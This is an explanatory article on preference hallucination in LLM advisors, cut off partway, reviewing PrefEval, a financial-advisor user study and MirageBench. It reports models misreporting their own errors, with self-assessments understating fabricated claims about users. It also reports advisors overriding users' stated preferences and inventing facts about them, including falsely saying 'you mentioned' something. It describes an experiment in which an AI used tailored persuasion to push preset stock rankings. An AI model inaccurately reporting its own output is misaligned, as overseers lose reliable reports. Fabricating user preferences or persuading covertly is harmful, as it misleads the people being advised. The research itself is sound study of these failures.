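# Preference hallucination in LLM advisors: when context overrides what the user said

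## What is preference hallucination, and where does an advisor's picture of its user come from?

Preference hallucination occurs when an advisor that runs on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, attributes to its user a preference that differs from the one the user stated, and bases its advice on that preference. Suppose a customer tells her bank's chatbot that she wants a regular income from her savings. A few messages later, the chatbot recommends a fund that pays nothing out, explaining that she doesn't need to draw on the money. Every figure it gives about the fund may be right, but it is wrong about what she wants.

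An LLM advisor can be any conversational system built on a large language model that gives people recommendations meant to fit them, such as a travel planner, a shopping assistant or a bank chatbot. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with a scoring method) that defines preference hallucination precisely enough for a program to count it. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) applied the term to LLM advisors for investors and reported that the surrounding context can override what an investor said. This can happen because of how such a system composes a reply.

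### What goes into a reply

A language model continues the text it is given. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes how probable each possible next token is. The system picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete. Training supplies the model's general knowledge, including its expectations about what people usually want. Any information specific to this user has to be in the context, which is the text the model has when the reply begins.

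An advisor's context usually has four ingredients. To make them concrete, take an invented customer, Ruth, and her equally invented bank.

The first source is the system prompt, the instructions and background that the advisor's operator places before the conversation. Ruth's bank uses this prompt, which she never sees, to ask for short, friendly answers and to restrict recommendations to the bank's own funds. The bank also states there that most customers who open the chat are saving for retirement.

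The conversation so far, including the advisor's own earlier replies, comes next. Ruth wrote, "I've retired, so from now on I want funds that pay me an income." Several messages about a tax form followed. Now she asks which fund should get the $20,000 left over from selling her apartment.

The context also includes retrieved documents, which a search component finds by looking for material related to the latest message. For Ruth, it finds fact sheets on three funds, one of which recommends a growth fund to investors who do not need to draw on their money.

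The last source is memory, the notes about a user that a system keeps from earlier conversations or connected accounts and puts back into the context. Ruth's file holds two notes from 2023: "saving for retirement, wants growth, reinvests dividends" and "no tobacco companies".

The investment advisor that Takayanagi and colleagues built began with preference elicitation, which means asking users questions to find out what they want. An LLM then condensed the investor's answers into a profile, with a few short sentences for each preference or a note that the answers held nothing relevant. The investor discussed each stock in a separate conversation, where the prompt contained a year of monthly prices, a summary of the company's business and material from its latest earnings call. The personalized versions of the advisor also received the profile, and some received instructions to adopt an extroverted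 or a conscientious personality. When an investor asked whether a stock was suitable, a personalized advisor therefore relied on a summary of the earlier interview, and nothing in the new context would show if that summary was wrong.

A preference can also be lost when a system selects which earlier exchanges to include in the prompt. In one set-up that Zhao and colleagues tested, a second model compares the user's new question with all the earlier exchanges. The five most similar go into the prompt above the question, with a caution that some may not be useful. Similarity is a sensible rule, but it can miss relevant exchanges. Ruth's remark about having retired, for example, might be left out because it doesn't look much like a question about the proceeds of an apartment.

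Even when Ruth's sentence is in the context, it is only fourteen words in a text that may run to thousands. An ordinary model has no separate slot for what Ruth wants that automatically outranks everything else. Chat formats mark who wrote what, and developers train models to give a user's words a certain weight, but those are learned tendencies, and the model still computes over the whole sequence. In Ruth's case, the old memory note, the growth fund's fact sheet and the bank's remark about its typical customer all point toward growth, as perhaps do the model's general expectations about people who ask which fund to buy. Only Ruth's sentence points toward income. It is easily the best evidence because it is recent, explicit and from Ruth herself, but it helps her only if the model treats it that way.

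### Stated and inferred preferences

A stated preference is a wish or constraint that the user has put into words, such as Ruth's wish for income. An inferred preference is a wish that the model attributes to the user based on other evidence or general expectations. For example, the advisor might conclude from Ruth's retirement that she dislikes risk.

PrefEval also distinguishes explicit from implicit preferences, but draws the line slightly differently. Its explicit preferences are single sentences such as "I have a phobia of birds." In one of its two implicit forms, the preference has to be inferred from a choice. For example, a user offered four video games picks the one without pixel-art graphics and says the others don't appeal. This suggests a dislike of pixel art, but the user may have already finished the other three. Zhao and colleagues concede that a choice among options does not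 guarantee the right reading. In the second implicit form, the user mentions the preference in passing during a conversation about something else. For example, a school librarian planning a reading event says she likes places with gluten-free snacks because of a severe intolerance. PrefEval calls this implicit because it is easy to miss, but the librarian has put her constraint into words, so it is a stated preference by the definition above.

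An advisor has to infer some preferences, because few people would put up with being asked about everything. Whether it should act on an inference depends on how good the evidence is. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) sort preferences into three states. A preference is established when the user has expressed it and nothing has contradicted it, uncertain when the evidence is thin or ambiguous, and revised when newer evidence has overtaken it. If a user has said she prefers savory food, the advisor should recommend something savory without further questions. Once she starts mentioning visits to local bakeries, it should ask, check or offer both. If she then says she has come to enjoy sweet things, it should drop the old assumption. Dey and colleagues call it overreach when an advisor acts on an uncertain preference as though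 it were settled, and over-probing when it keeps asking about something the user has already settled.

### PrefEval's definition and its four error types

Each PrefEval test pairs a preference with a question that a generic answer would probably get wrong. The user with the bird phobia asks for a good interactive pet for an apartment. A user who will drive only electric vehicles asks for a car with luxury and performance. An LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers against a written rubric, then answers four yes/no questions about the reply. Does it violate the user's preference? Does it acknowledge any preference? If so, does it hallucinate the preference by restating it differently from what the user said? Is the reply helpful?

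The answers sort failures into four types:

| Judge's question | Preference-unaware violation | Preference hallucination violation | Inconsistency violation | Unhelpful response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply violate the preference? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it acknowledge a preference? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes or no |
| Is that preference hallucinated? | Not applicable | Yes | No | Not applicable |
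| Is the reply helpful? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The advisor's answer to Ruth could fail in each of these ways. If it recommends the growth fund for its ten-year record and never mentions income, that is a preference-unaware violation, and to Ruth it looks as though the advisor has forgotten what she said. If it recommends the same fund and says "since you told me you don't need to draw on this money", that is a preference hallucination. It commits an inconsistency violation if it says "As you want a regular income, I'd suggest the growth fund", because that fund pays no income. And if it apologizes that it knows nothing about her preferences and asks her to describe them, the response is unhelpful, because she already has.

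PrefEval counts a reply as a preference hallucination only if it fabricates or misattributes a preference and also violates the true one. This definition is narrower than the ordinary sense of the term. If an advisor wrongly told Ruth she didn't need the money but recommended an income fund anyway, PrefEval wouldn't count the reply as a preference hallucination.

The checks also depend on what the reply states explicitly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), which reuses PrefEval's judge, the "acknowledges" check extracts a quotation of the preference from the reply, and the "hallucinates" check compares that quotation with the original. If no quotation is extracted, the judge's instructions count the reply as not hallucinating. Suppose the 2023 note leads Ruth's advisor to recommend the growth fund, but the reply never mentions the note or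 any wish for growth. PrefEval classifies that reply as "unaware", together with replies in which the advisor simply lost track of her preference. This method therefore counts only the preference hallucinations that the advisor states in its reply.

The judge's instructions could also lead it to undercount inconsistency violations. They tell it to answer "yes" on violation when the reply contradicts the user's preference without giving a reason and without acknowledging the preference at all. This works well enough for preference hallucination, because a reply that cites a wish Ruth never had has not acknowledged her actual preference. But in an inconsistency violation, the reply acknowledges the right preference and then breaks it, so a judge that followed the wording exactly would not answer "yes".

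### Errors that are easy to confuse with it

Preference hallucination is a false claim about what the user wants. It differs from factual hallucination, which is a false claim about the world, such as saying that the growth fund paid a dividend when it never did. It also differs from sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear, because the error lies in identifying what they want.

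Three other errors lie closer, and researchers have measured them more often.

Over-inference means making claims about a user that the user's own statements do not support, whether or not the claims contradict anything the user said. Ruth has said nothing about risk, so if the advisor writes "given your low tolerance for risk", it is over-inferring. This is not a preference hallucination, because Ruth has not stated a preference that the claim could differ from. It would be one if she had said earlier that she could live with some ups and downs.

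In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) sort claims about a user into four classes. A grounded claim restates what the user said, and a reasonable claim goes one common-sense step further. A stereotype claim applies expectations about a group to the individual, and a fabricated claim has no basis in the evidence. Only the last two count as over-inference. For Ruth, "you've retired" is grounded and "you no longer draw a salary" is reasonable. "You're cautious with money" is a stereotype if the only evidence is that she is retired, and "you'd like to leave something to your grandchildren" is fabricated. Calling Ruth cautious would still be over-inference if it turned out to be true, because nothing she said justified the claim.

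An advisor can fairly infer some missing details from the evidence, but only the user can supply others. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a phone on someone's behalf, uses this distinction to classify mistakes. When only the user can supply a detail, the agent may not notice that it is missing and accept the app's pre-filled value, which the benchmark calls a silent default. If the agent notices but guesses instead of asking, the mistake is a silent guess. A wrong inference occurs when the user's history does contain the answer but the agent infers the wrong one.

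An advisor that over-infers can also present its guess as something the user said. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) reproduces a conversation in which an assistant trained to find out how a user likes to learn begins its questions with "You mentioned". For instance, it tells the user that they mentioned a preference for auditory repetition. The user, simulated by a language model, had not mentioned one but went along with the claim.

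In over-personalization, the advisor applies a real preference where it doesn't belong. Suppose Ruth asks about a first savings account for her teenage nephew, and the advisor steers her toward one with a regular payout because she wants income for herself. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) describes this pattern as remembering the right thing but using it too often, too explicitly or in the wrong context. *OP-Bench* (2026), which studies the same problem in agents with memory, adds that the results can feel forced or intrusive. In an example from *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), a user who refuses to see tribute bands is choosing a restaurant for their parents' anniversary, and the assistant applies the user's rule about concerts by advising them to stick with "the original Osteria Barolo".

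A stale memory is a stored fact or preference that later information has made untrue, such as Ruth's 2023 note about growth. Staleness describes where an error came from, so it can overlap with preference hallucination, depending on what the user has said since. Ruth has told the advisor outright that she now wants income. If it answers "as you're saving for retirement and want growth", it has used a stale memory and also attributed to her a preference that differs from the one she stated. If she had only mentioned her retirement party and not income, the same reply would still be stale, but it wouldn't override a newly stated preference. Dey and colleagues draw a similar boundary in their benchmark, where a preference counts as revised while the recorded value is out of date, and as established again once the user states the new one.

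Not all researchers classify these cases the same way. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a parent planning a child's birthday party says that budget is not a concern. The assistant recalls that the parent once skipped an expensive trip to Las Vegas, and plans a cheap party. Liu and colleagues classify this as an unsupported inference, under over-personalization. By the definitions used here, it is a preference hallucination, because the parent stated a preference about money and the assistant planned around the opposite one.

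## What did the study of financial advisors find?

The claim that context can override an investor's words comes from a small experiment. Takayanagi and colleagues recruited 64 people from universities in the UK and Japan and analyzed the results of 60. Their advisor ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in July 2024 for anyone to download. They wanted to know whether the advisor could find out what an investor wants, whether the investor then makes better choices, and whether the advisor's personality matters. They raised preference hallucination when they tried to explain why some interviews had gone wrong.

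### A role-play with known answers

Each participant played an invented investor, described in a story of 150 to 200 words, instead of talking about their own money. This made the study somewhat less realistic, but it let the researchers present the same needs to the advisor many times and know what it should find out.

One of the three investors is a healthcare enthusiast who wants growth and takes measured risks. Another is a conservative saver who wants a steady income. The third is a risk-taker who buys undervalued companies in cyclical industries, which boom and slump with the economy. Participants had to infer three investment preferences from each investor's story. The conservative saver is Jason Matthews, a married 30-year-old who works for an insurance company and likes predictable days. A careful reader can infer that Jason wants value stocks (shares that look cheap for what the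 company earns or owns), regular dividends, and defensive stocks, which hold up when the economy turns down.

In the opening interview, the advisor asked about topics such as industry and dividends. After each answer, the model checked whether it had covered every topic, and it wrote the profile once it was confident that it had. Takayanagi and colleagues list six steps in the procedure, and none of them has the participant check the profile.

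The participant then discussed four stocks with the advisor, one at a time. The researchers set the conversations on December 30, 2023, so that the model could not have learned in training what the stocks did next. Takayanagi, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), whose own advisor platform also covers one stock at a time, say in *FinPersona* that this lets researchers follow each decision more closely and keeps the prompts short enough for the model to handle.

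A financial expert had already given each stock a score from 0 to 3, with one point for every preference it satisfied. For Jason, Coca-Cola scored 3, Walmart 2, JPMorgan Chase 1 and Amazon 0. After the four conversations, the participant rated how likely they were to buy each stock, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking with the expert's.

Each participant did this with two advisors. Some compared a plain advisor with a personalized one, and the others compared two personalized advisors, one extroverted and one conscientious.

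### How much the advisor captured

Takayanagi and colleagues score an interview by its elicitation accuracy, which is the share of the investor's preferences in the story that the profile gets right. They compared the profile with the story by hand. Suppose Jason's profile correctly says that he wants value stocks and regular dividends but wrongly says that he prefers cyclical companies. It gets two of his three preferences right, so the interview scores 0.67.

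For comparison, a human expert did the same job with three participants per investor. Each participant had three preferences, making nine per investor, so the expert's scores can be converted back into whole numbers of preferences.

| Investor | LLM advisor | Human expert | Preferences the expert captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth-oriented | 0.78 | 0.78 | 7 of 9 |
| Conservative income | 0.82 | 0.89 | 8 of 9 |
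| Risk-taking | 0.53 | 0.89 | 8 of 9 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.85 | 23 of 27 |

On the first two investors, the LLM advisor did about as well as the expert. The difference on the conservative saver was less than one of the expert's nine preferences. The gap on the risk-taker is probably real despite the tiny sample, though its size is much less certain. If the expert's true rate had been only 0.53, the chance of capturing at least eight of the nine preferences would have been about 3%. That calculation assumes the preferences are independent, but they are not fully independent because each participant supplied three of them.

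Takayanagi and colleagues describe 0.53 as close to random. That description is fair for a preference with two options, such as value or growth, where random guessing would be right half the time. Random guessing would be right less often for a preferred industry, which has more than two options.

The advisor may have done worse on the risk-taker because that profile is harder to guess. Someone who wants steady returns usually likes dividends and well-established companies too, so a model could fill in much of Jason's profile from the first hint. The growth investor is nearly as typical. But the risk-taker combines a taste for volatility and cyclical industries with value stocks, which have a reputation for caution. A model that relied on general patterns among investors would do well on the first two and badly on the risk-taker, which matches the table. The experiment can't establish that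 this happened, but the possibility makes the two good scores weaker evidence that the advisor was using the participants' answers.

The score also doesn't account for anything the advisor adds. If the advisor got all three of Jason's preferences right in his profile but added that he loves technology companies, the profile's accuracy would still be a perfect 1. The advisor could have added something like this because its topics included industry, which none of Jason's three preferences cover.

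### What the researchers think went wrong

Takayanagi and colleagues reviewed the failures by hand and found that some participants had misunderstood investment terms. They also found that the advisor had hallucinated preferences or let the surrounding conversation override what the participant had said. They judged that this happened more often when the participant was unsure or contradictory.

In the study's example of a contradiction, an investor asks for non-cyclical stocks and later shows an interest in the consumer discretionary sector. That sector covers things people can put off buying, such as cars and holidays, so it is cyclical by definition. No profile can satisfy both statements. If an LLM advisor silently picks one, it overrides the other, and the investor, who doesn't know the two conflict, may never find out. A human advisor would probably notice the conflict and ask about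 it.

It is debatable whether this should count as the model's error. In the slides for their conference talk, Takayanagi and colleagues separate user errors from LLM errors, and they count the consumer discretionary case as a user error. They do the same with a participant who likes companies with high growth potential but chooses value stocks when the advisor asks about style.

In the study's example of preference hallucination proper, an investor says, "I'm young and looking for aggressive growth", and adds that some risk is fine. The advisor recommends conservative value stocks that pay dividends, such as large utilities, because it inferred that the investor was cautious from an earlier remark about liking "stable companies" or a mention of "long-term investing".

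This is a good illustration of context overriding a clear statement, but it is slightly awkward because the context is the investor's own earlier words. The advisor is wrong to favor a vague remark over a later, explicit request, but its caution has some basis in what the investor said. The case also reads more like a constructed illustration than a transcript. It doesn't specify which of two things the investor had said earlier, and it has the advisor choosing what to recommend, whereas the researchers picked the stocks in the experiment.

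The slides also describe an investor who wavers between growth and value. The model settles on growth without confirming it. That is an error, which Dey and colleagues would call overreach, but the investor has no firm preference for the model to override.

Takayanagi and colleagues didn't count the cases of preference hallucination, and their accuracy score doesn't show how many there were. The score compares the profile with the story, while preference hallucination is a mismatch between the profile and what the participant said. The score also falls when a participant misreads the story and asks for the wrong thing, even if the advisor records the request faithfully, and when the advisor ends the interview too early and leaves a topic blank.

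The advisor missed 47% of the risk-taker's preferences and about 30% overall, so at most those shares of preferences could have been replaced with false ones in the profiles. The true shares could be far lower. The accuracy score doesn't cover any further hallucinations that arose later, in the conversations about stocks.

The expert's result is the best reason to think that participants weren't solely to blame for the LLM advisor's failures. Three people played the same risk-taker for the expert, who missed only one preference in nine, so it was possible to act out the story. But a human expert can notice that a client is confused and clear it up with a question or two. The LLM advisor may have failed mainly because it couldn't do this, and only occasionally because it overrode a clear statement, though the published scores are also compatible with frequent overriding.

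### From a wrong profile to a wrong stock

A mistake in the profile carries over into all four stock conversations. Once the profile wrongly lists growth as Jason's goal, an advisor can use accurate facts to make Amazon sound right for him.

Takayanagi and colleagues measured the effect on decisions using Spearman's rank correlation between the participant's ranking and the expert's. The correlation is 1 if the rankings agree, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With four stocks and no ties, it equals 1 minus one-tenth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. If a participant playing Jason puts Amazon first and leaves the others in the expert's order, Amazon is three places too high and each of the others is one place too low, so the squares add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, and the correlation is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2.

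Participants with the plain advisor averaged a correlation of 0.110, barely better than shuffling the stocks. With the personalized advisor, the average rose to 0.310. The researchers then split the personalized group by whether the interview had succeeded, meaning that the profile contained at least two of the three preferences. The correlation was 0.481 after a successful interview and −0.228 after a failed one, which is roughly the score of the imaginary participant who makes Jason's worst stock their favorite.

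Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that personalization helps only if the advisor has understood the investor, and that a misunderstanding can leave the investor worse off than no personalization. The first claim is better supported than the second.

The average for failed interviews, −0.228, comes from very few people. Successful interviews averaged 0.481, so about three quarters of the interviews must have succeeded to give the overall average of 0.310. If half of the 60 participants took part in this comparison, only about seven had a failed interview. If seven people ranked four stocks at random, their average would typically be about 0.22 above or below zero, so −0.228 is hard to distinguish from the effect of useless advice. By the same rough estimate, the gap between successful and failed interviews is nearly three times what chance would typically produce, but the gap between failed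 personalization and the plain advisor is only about 1.4 times the typical chance gap. A wrong profile may well do active harm, but these data don't establish it.

Participants were not randomly assigned to a good or a bad profile. Someone who believes that consumer discretionary stocks are non-cyclical will probably give a confusing interview and then struggle to rank the stocks, whatever the advisor tells them. The risk-taker probably also accounts for many of the failures, because accuracy was much lower for that investor, and each investor had a different set of four stocks. Some of the difference between 0.481 and −0.228 may therefore come from the participants and the stocks, which could also have affected the quality of the profile. A cleaner test would give some participants a deliberately wrong profile and compare their rankings with everyone else's.

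### Whether participants noticed

The participants in this experiment apparently couldn't tell when an advisor had misunderstood them, so they were unlikely to correct a wrong profile.

After the stock conversations, participants rated each advisor on a seven-point scale for seven qualities, including trust, usefulness and whether "the advisor understands my needs". The personalized advisor led to rankings closer to the expert's, but Takayanagi and colleagues found a significant improvement in only one rating, for how well the advisor provided financial knowledge. In an earlier pilot of FinPersona with 20 users, personalization also made decisions more accurate without necessarily making people more satisfied.

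The study's most quoted result comes from comparing an extroverted advisor with a conscientious one. Participants who talked to the extrovert ranked the stocks less well, with a correlation of 0.122 against 0.260. They also did worse when only successful interviews were counted, at 0.243 against 0.365. But participants liked the extrovert better. On their poster for the study, Takayanagi and colleagues put willingness to use the advisor about 12% higher for the extrovert and overall satisfaction about 6% higher.

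Ratings seem to have followed the advisor's manner, not the quality of the participants' decisions, which is worrying for any company that judges its advisor by customer satisfaction. The evidence is a little too weak to conclude that people prefer the advisor that gives worse advice. With about 30 people in the comparison, a difference of 0.14 between two average correlations is roughly what chance would typically produce.

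Participants may have been less alert than real investors because they were role-playing assigned preferences and had no savings at stake. A person planning their own retirement might well object if told they don't need an income. On the other hand, participants could check the advice against a written description of their assigned preferences, which few real investors have.

Research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that their choice has been swapped for another, suggests that the problem goes beyond role-play. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI-written responses and explain their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed every one. Many defended the choice they hadn't made. These were judgments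 about unfamiliar text, where few people have much at stake. Wu reports that in earlier experiments on moral attitudes, participants caught between a third and a half of the reversals. An investor with firm views would presumably do better than Wu's participants, but a beginner might not.

In a larger experiment that comes closer to investment advice, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of what the participant thought. For half of the participants, it tailored its arguments to their demographics and values without changing the recommendation or the evidence. Tailoring raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of a bigger move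 toward the AI's ranking.

Appealing to who participants were had no detectable effect on their ratings of the AI's correctness, trustworthiness and five other qualities, although they did report feeling more influenced. Every ranking of the three stocks was defensible, so the similar ratings don't mean that participants failed to spot bad advice. The experiment shows that an advisor can change people's decisions by appealing to who they are while barely affecting how they rate it. If the appeal rests on a false picture of the investor, a satisfaction survey is unlikely to reveal the error.

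Rahman and colleagues also give a reason not to generalize from the popularity of the extroverted advisor. When they matched the AI's style to each participant's own personality, neither the rankings nor the ratings reliably changed. Their manipulation differed from that of Takayanagi and colleagues, who gave everyone the same extroverted advisor, but the result suggests that the appeal of a particular style depends on the details.

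### Would a newer model do the same?

Llama 3.1 8B was a small model even in 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. They would probably fail less often to connect "consumer discretionary" with "cyclical". It is harder to guess whether they also give less weight to a stray remark about stable companies, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with them. *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of how LLMs allocate investments, still lists conversations in which the model actively gathers information as something researchers have yet to test.

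In *GUIDE*, the closest follow-up on interviewing investors, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) tested a system that keeps an explicit numerical estimate of what the investor cares about and chooses each question by how much the answer should narrow down the ranking of portfolios. They compared it with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini conducting interviews on their own. Each method had 15 rounds of questions to find the best of 75 portfolios for investors such as an aggressive young saver and a conservative retiree.

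The study measured regret, which is how far the recommended portfolio falls short of the best one for the investor's hidden priorities. In the first few rounds, GUIDE reached its lowest regret at least as quickly as the plain LLMs. This is useful evidence about efficiency, but low regret doesn't show that the advisor understood the investor correctly. Two investors with different priorities can have the same best portfolio, and an advisor that confuses them will then have zero regret.

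The clients in that test were also simulated by another model, Claude Sonnet 5, working from fixed priorities. Such clients are unlikely to reproduce the confusion over financial terms that gave Llama so much trouble. They can also hide a hallucination. In the *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* conversation, the simulated user went along with preferences it had never expressed, so the mistake went unnoticed during training. A person might not object either, but we can only learn how often people object by testing with them.

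In *ShiJianBench*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) follow simulated investors through several years of Chinese fund prices to see how an advisor's messages affect their decisions. This covers the consequences of advice over a much longer period than four short conversations. But the advisor receives the investor's profile ready-made, so it never conducts an interview in which it could get the profile wrong.

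In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that seven current models closely followed a client's stated attitude to risk when the prompt was short. When the researchers added a line calling such answers unreliable, the average share of stocks the models recommended to clients who refused all financial risk rose from 4% to 22%.

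## How often do models invent facts about a user, and do they drop them when the user says otherwise?

Models often invent facts about their users. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues published results for 12 models on MirageBench, a benchmark for over-inference. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims about the user went beyond what the user had revealed.

There is much less evidence on whether a model drops an invented fact once the user contradicts it. The existing evidence suggests a real problem, because unsupported notes can stay in memory and hints about who a user is can weaken the effect of what the user said outright. But none of these tests counts preference hallucinations. MirageBench counts over-inference, and the most direct test of whether context can override a user's words concerns traits such as gender and race rather than what the user wants.

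### Three facts and six requests

Each of the 150 invented users in MirageBench has a profile of 15 attributes, such as occupation, diet and living situation. The model sees only three sentences that the user supposedly said in the past, so most of the profile is hidden from it. One user, Alex Chen, for example, works as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat called Pixel that knocked over a cup of coffee.

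The model then answers six requests. It writes a dating profile, plans a weekend in an unfamiliar city, writes a letter of recommendation, picks a $100 birthday gift, describes the user's home and says what stresses the user most.

An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.7, extracts every claim about the user from each reply and sorts it as grounded, reasonable, stereotype or fabricated. The judge uses only the three sentences as evidence, so if a reply describes Alex as introverted because software engineers often are, the claim counts as a stereotype, even though it matches the hidden profile.

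The judge sorted 143,616 claims in all. The over-inference rate is the share of claims in the last two classes. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest rate of the 12 models, at 48.7%. Of its 12,687 claims, 9.3% were stereotypes and 39.4% were fabricated. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, at 35.1%, and the average was 41.6%.

The rate depended more on the request than on the model:

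| Request | Over-inference | Fabricated | Stereotype | Reasonable | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday gift | 27.0% | 18.3% | 8.8% | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| Dating profile | 28.5% | 24.0% | 4.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| Weekend itinerary | 38.7% | 28.5% | 10.2% | 35.3% | 26.0% |
| Main source of stress | 39.8% | 30.7% | 9.1% | 38.2% | 22.0% |
| Letter of recommendation | 48.2% | 40.4% | 7.8% | 39.8% | 12.0% |
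| Describe the user's home | 57.8% | 38.0% | 19.8% | 27.2% | 15.0% |

One of three explanations Sun and colleagues offer is that models fall back on general expectations when they lack evidence. This fits the home descriptions, which had by far the largest share of stereotypes. A model told only that Alex is a software engineer, for example, describes a modern, functional apartment.

Another explanation is that a letter of recommendation is supposed to praise specific achievements, so the model invents some, such as mentoring junior colleagues. Nothing about climbing or a cat suggests mentoring, and it isn't much of a stereotype either, which would explain why the letters had the most fabrication but few stereotypes.

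The last possible explanation is length, since a longer reply has to draw more claims from the same three facts. Length correlated with over-inference (0.59), but that figure relies on the models' assessments of their own replies, which are unreliable. By the judge's count, length can't fully explain over-inference. Gemini 3 Flash made the most claims of any model but had a roughly average rate of 41.1%, while GPT-4o mini made about 4,000 fewer claims and had a higher rate of 45.1%.

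Fifty of the benchmark's users fit common stereotypes, fifty defy them and fifty do neither. Derek Park, one of those who defy them, is a kindergarten teacher who has just knitted a scarf for his girlfriend and deadlifted 500 pounds. Models over-inferred less about counter-stereotypical users (37.0%) than about stereotypical (44.8%) or neutral ones (43.9%), and the gap between the stereotypical and counter-stereotypical groups appeared in all 12 models. An unusual combination of facts may make models less likely to guess from a stereotype. If so, ordinary users are most at risk, because models already have a stereotype to apply to them.

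The judge seems to have applied its rubric fairly well. A human annotator labeled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers, and the two agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. In 14 of the 20 disagreements, the human flagged a claim that the judge had not. The sample had equal numbers from each of the judge's four classes. Reweighted to match the actual mix of classes, the human's labels would put the average rate about four points above the judge's 41.6%. The study used only one annotator and one judge. Relying on a single judge matters a little for the ranking, because the judge belongs to the same family as Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate.

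### Requests that call for invention

Some of these tasks arguably leave the model no choice but to invent facts. Nobody can describe an unseen home without making things up, and the user invited a guess by asking what the model *thinks* the home looks like. The instructions before every request further encourage invention by telling the model to be specific and personalized.

The rubric makes the problem worse because it doesn't treat the request as evidence. Suppose a user asks for a weekend itinerary and the reply mentions that the user is planning a weekend trip. The judge is supposed to count that as over-inference, because none of the three facts mentions a trip. Sun and colleagues defend this by arguing that a real system has no special access to its user's intentions, which isn't convincing when the user has just asked for an itinerary. They accept, however, that the rates for such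 tasks are upper bounds.

The objection accounts for only part of the overall over-inference rate. The home descriptions and letters supply about 40% of all claims, and leaving them out lowers the rate from about 42% to 34%. Choosing a gift is probably the request most like ordinary advice, and a model can do it well using only what the user said, for example by suggesting a chalk bag for a climber. Even for that request, 27% of claims were over-inference, and the best model's rate was 21.8%.

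When a user asks for detail, a model can also respond without presenting guesses as facts. In a letter of recommendation, it could leave blanks for the user to fill in. This matters more for some requests than others. A user can dismiss a wrong detail in a description of their home, but an employer will read the letter as true. And if an investment advisor invents a client's tolerance for risk, it can base its recommendations on that guess.

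A better reason for caution about the numbers is that the models had only three facts about each user. Sun and colleagues chose that number to imitate the start of a relationship, when a model has enough information to attempt personalization but not enough to do it reliably. An advisor that has interviewed its client might invent less, but MirageBench can't show how much less.

### Asking a model what it can infer

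The same models did far better when they had to label and explain each claim. Sun and colleagues gave them the three facts and asked them to list everything they could reasonably infer, mark each item as stated or inferred, and briefly explain it. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these claims incorrect, on average 38.6 percentage points below the over-inference rate in the six tasks.

So the models read the three facts correctly. A model that can list what follows from a user climbing and having a cat will still write a letter full of achievements that those facts don't support. An advisor's sensible answer to "What do you know about me?" is therefore weak evidence that its recommendations are based on the same knowledge.

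Sun and colleagues call the gap a form of "behavioral dishonesty" because the models recognize unwarranted inferences when asked but produce them anyway. This seems too strong. The list request asks for reasonable inferences and lets the model stop when it runs out of them, while a dating profile has to sound like a person, so part of the gap must come from the difference between the tasks. A fairer comparison would ask for the same gift recommendation twice, once requiring the model to cite the user's words for every claim.

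### Why a model's own report misleads

Sun and colleagues tested whether developers could have each model check its own replies and then choose the model with the lowest count of invented facts. Each model extracted the claims from its own reply and sorted them into the same four classes.

Qwen3-8B labeled 13.0% of its own claims as over-inference, the lowest self-reported rate of any model tested, but the judge's figure for it was 48.7%, the highest. A developer who relied on the self-reports would therefore pick the model the judge rated worst. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest self-reported rate at 58.2%, compared with the judge's 43.1%.

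The likely reason is that each model labels its own responses, and some are more lenient than others. A lenient model labels nearly everything a reasonable inference, so its low figure reflects its labeling rather than how often it invents facts.

Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between self-reported and judged over-inference was −0.60, meaning that models that reported less over-inference tended to be judged to do more of it. But the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval, −0.90 to +0.06, is consistent with anything from a strong inverse relationship to none. The result also depends heavily on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, the two models that reported the least over-inference. Without them, the correlation shrinks to −0.33. The safe conclusion is that self-reports don't help identify the better model. It is uncertain whether lower self-reports indicate a worse one.

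Self-reports are more useful for comparing replies from a single model, because the same strictness applies to every reply. Sun and colleagues measured how often a model's self-report gave a higher over-inference rate to a reply from the worse half of its output than to one from the better half. The results ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-plus, both from Alibaba, where guessing would give 0.5. A developer could reasonably use self-reported rates to decide which replies to review.

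### What happens to a wrong guess in memory

A fact that a model invents in a reply disappears when the conversation ends, unless the system saves it. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a small pilot with two users over eight rounds. In each round, the model received a new message and its notes about the user, and returned updated notes.

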